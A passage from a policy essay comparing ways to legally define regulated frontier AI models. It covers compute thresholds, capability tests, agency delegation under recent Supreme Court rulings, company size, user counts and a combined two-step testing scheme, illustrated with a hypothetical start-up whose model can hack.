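Kumar and Manning studied thresholds tied to the largest training run so far. A regulator could, for instance, announce the size of the largest run every three months and cover any new model within a factor of ten of it. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. By comparison, the medians in their main forecast imply about 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028. A steadier number of covered models would make it easier for a regulator to plan staffing.

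If Sacks's figure of 10^27 for leading models is right, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would now be 10^26, the same as in the state laws. The start-up's model used about 1/167 as much compute as a run of 10^27, so it would be well below the threshold.

A relative line would also miss more of these models over time. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, so does the line. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold drop each year. The line could therefore rise about 11-fold each year relative to the compute needed to train a model with a particular dangerous ability. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a relative line depends partly on whether risk comes from the amount of compute itself or from how close a model is to the frontier. Closeness to the frontier only partly determines the risk from a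 model that can break into a hospital's computers. Defenders with better models may be able to find and fix the flaws first, but a stronger model does not protect a hospital that does not update its software.

This approach also has practical problems. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so a company could not calculate the threshold until the regulator announced it. A developer could also change its rivals' duties by training a much larger model. If one company released a model trained with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and most of its competitors' new models would leave the category.

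### Testing what a model can do

A capability test avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds because it measures the ability that worries lawmakers. It can set a fixed level, such as carrying out a particular attack on a test network without help, or it can compare each model with the best ones available, as the AI Act does.

If the threshold is a fixed level of capability, more models will reach it every year, so the category will grow much as it does under a fixed compute threshold. That growth may be appropriate, since a tenth model with the same dangerous ability is still dangerous. Comparing models with the best ones available keeps the category small, but it drops older models that are still dangerous.

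The start-up's model would pass either kind of test if someone ran it. But if the result decides whether the start-up has any duties, it has no duty to run the test. The result also comes too late for precautions during training, such as protecting a half-finished model against theft.

*Legal Considerations* discusses legally defining frontier models by the risk they pose, which would exclude a capable model that is demonstrably safe. But risk is even harder to measure than capability.

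A law could also cover only models that regulators do not yet understand. The United States does something similar with chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have already made there, and any substance not on it counts as new and faces extra rules. AI models would leave the regulated category as regulators became familiar with them. The start-up's model might not be covered, since its hacking skills match those of models regulators already know. Someone would also have to decide when regulators know a model well enough to remove it from the category.

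The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* proposes having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that already tests some advanced models, define frontier models. Congress would direct it to consult companies, base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks in question, and update it regularly. The think tank argues that legal definitions may otherwise diverge further. It also worries about covering too many models, because Epoch AI projects that the number trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will grow.

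A federal body could update its tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law, for example by adding hacking skills to the definition. The proposal does not specify what would require a developer to submit a model for testing. Companies would also have some influence over the definition that determines whether they have duties, although it is hard to see how anyone could write good tests without their help.

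### How far Congress can delegate the definition

A federal agency can only use the powers that Congress gives it, and *Legal Considerations* explains how this could limit a definition that changes over time. The first constraint is speed, because an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, collect and answer public comments, publish the final version and wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. The work before the final version takes several months to several years, and a White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. If the process takes 18 months and the largest training run grows fourfold a year, the largest run will be eight times larger by the end.

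Congress can shorten these steps by law. An agency can also skip some of them for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on exports of AI chips to China.

Courts are also now less willing to accept an agency's definition. Until 2024, federal courts had to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law (*Chevron* deference). The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

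The paper illustrates the change with a dispute over the word "small". In 2010 a Department of Energy rule counted motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors". A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were too powerful to be small. In 2011 a court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Today a court would choose whichever of the two readings it found more faithful to the law. An AI company could bring the same kind of case over "frontier", which is no clearer than "small".

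Congress can avoid much of this problem by explicitly telling an agency to define the term. But if the law lets the agency update only the amount of compute, the agency may not be able to switch to capability tests when compute stops working as a measure.

Giving an agency very broad power carries a different risk. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test, because a new kind of AI needs little compute. Under the law, the agency must set and update "technical conditions" for frontier models. A court inclined to limit regulation might decide that this wording did not clearly permit such a large change.

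Congress also cannot hand over its legislative power without giving guidance on how to use it. This rule is now easy to satisfy, and the Supreme Court has used it to strike down laws only twice, both in 1935. Some justices want a stricter version.

A law that put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of the definition would therefore be safest if it named capabilities as the basis, listed the risks that matter and stated that the definition could change. Anthropic similarly says its own framework would pair the agency's authority with procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against overbroad discretion. These limits apply to federal agencies, and a state such as California would have to follow its own rules on delegation.

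### Company size

One argument for regulating by company is that some risk comes from how a developer operates. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine a developer as a whole, because its security practices, decision-making and internal use of AI all affect safety. A model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. A compute threshold for individual models gives a regulator little reason to look at any of this.

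A company test can also cover small models from large developers. Under Anthropic's framework, a covered developer would have to include every model it offered to customers in its six-monthly risk report. If a large laboratory had trained the start-up's model, its report would have to discuss that model, even though training it took only 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

A test based on company size alone would also exclude the start-up, because its $80 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending are both below Anthropic's cutoffs. This will be a common result, because the methods that reduce the compute needed for a capable model also reduce the money needed. As dangerous models become cheaper to build, small companies will build them more often.

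Lowering the spending cutoff to $300 million would cover this start-up but not one that spent $200 million. A spending test would also need to define AI research and development, because a company with 100 engineers who work partly on AI and partly on other software could truthfully report quite different totals.

### Number of users

A test based on the number of users suits harms that grow with a product's popularity, such as bad medical advice. *Legal Considerations* calls it a useful indication of the kind of risk a model poses, but usually not enough on its own. Online services can easily count accounts, but one person may have several accounts and many employees of a company may share one.

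The start-up has 3,000 business customers in Europe, well under the 10,000 at which the AI Act presumes a model has a high impact on the market. If that number doubled every six months, it would pass 10,000 after about ten months. An attacker trying to break into computer systems would need only one account, which they could have opened on the day of release.

The user count would be even less informative if the start-up published the model's parameters, because people could then run copies on their own computers and nobody would know how many copies there were. A download figure would not help much, because one download could serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. A threshold based on user numbers also cannot cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

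### Combining the tests

The effect of combining conditions depends largely on whether a model has to meet all of them or only one. Anthropic's proposal requires both a minimum amount of compute and a minimum company size, which protects small companies but excludes the start-up, which meets neither condition. The AI Act requires only one, so the Commission could designate the start-up's model because of its abilities. But the Commission would first have to find the model, since the start-up has no duty to notify it.

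Lawmakers could close this gap with a two-step process. Every developer of a general-purpose model above 10^24 FLOP would have to run a short, standard set of tests for dangerous abilities, or give a government body access to run them. Only developers whose models had worrying results would face further duties, whatever the size of the company. The start-up's model would be tested, and its hacking skills would trigger the full duties. This follows Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter, but with a much lower threshold and a much less demanding first step.

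There would be many models to test. Kumar and Manning's data contain 19 notable models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2023, and there must be far more now, since they forecast about 77 above 10^25 by the end of 2026. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, so $200,000 of tests would raise the cost by more than a quarter. A government body could run the tests for free, but it would need the staff to test perhaps hundreds of models a year. Tests short enough to be affordable would also miss some dangerous abilities, and a developer could still stay below 10^24 by distilling a stronger model into a very small one.

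Sacks's objection would be much stronger against this arrangement than against Anthropic's. The first step would not exempt small companies, because the start-up in the example is a small company.
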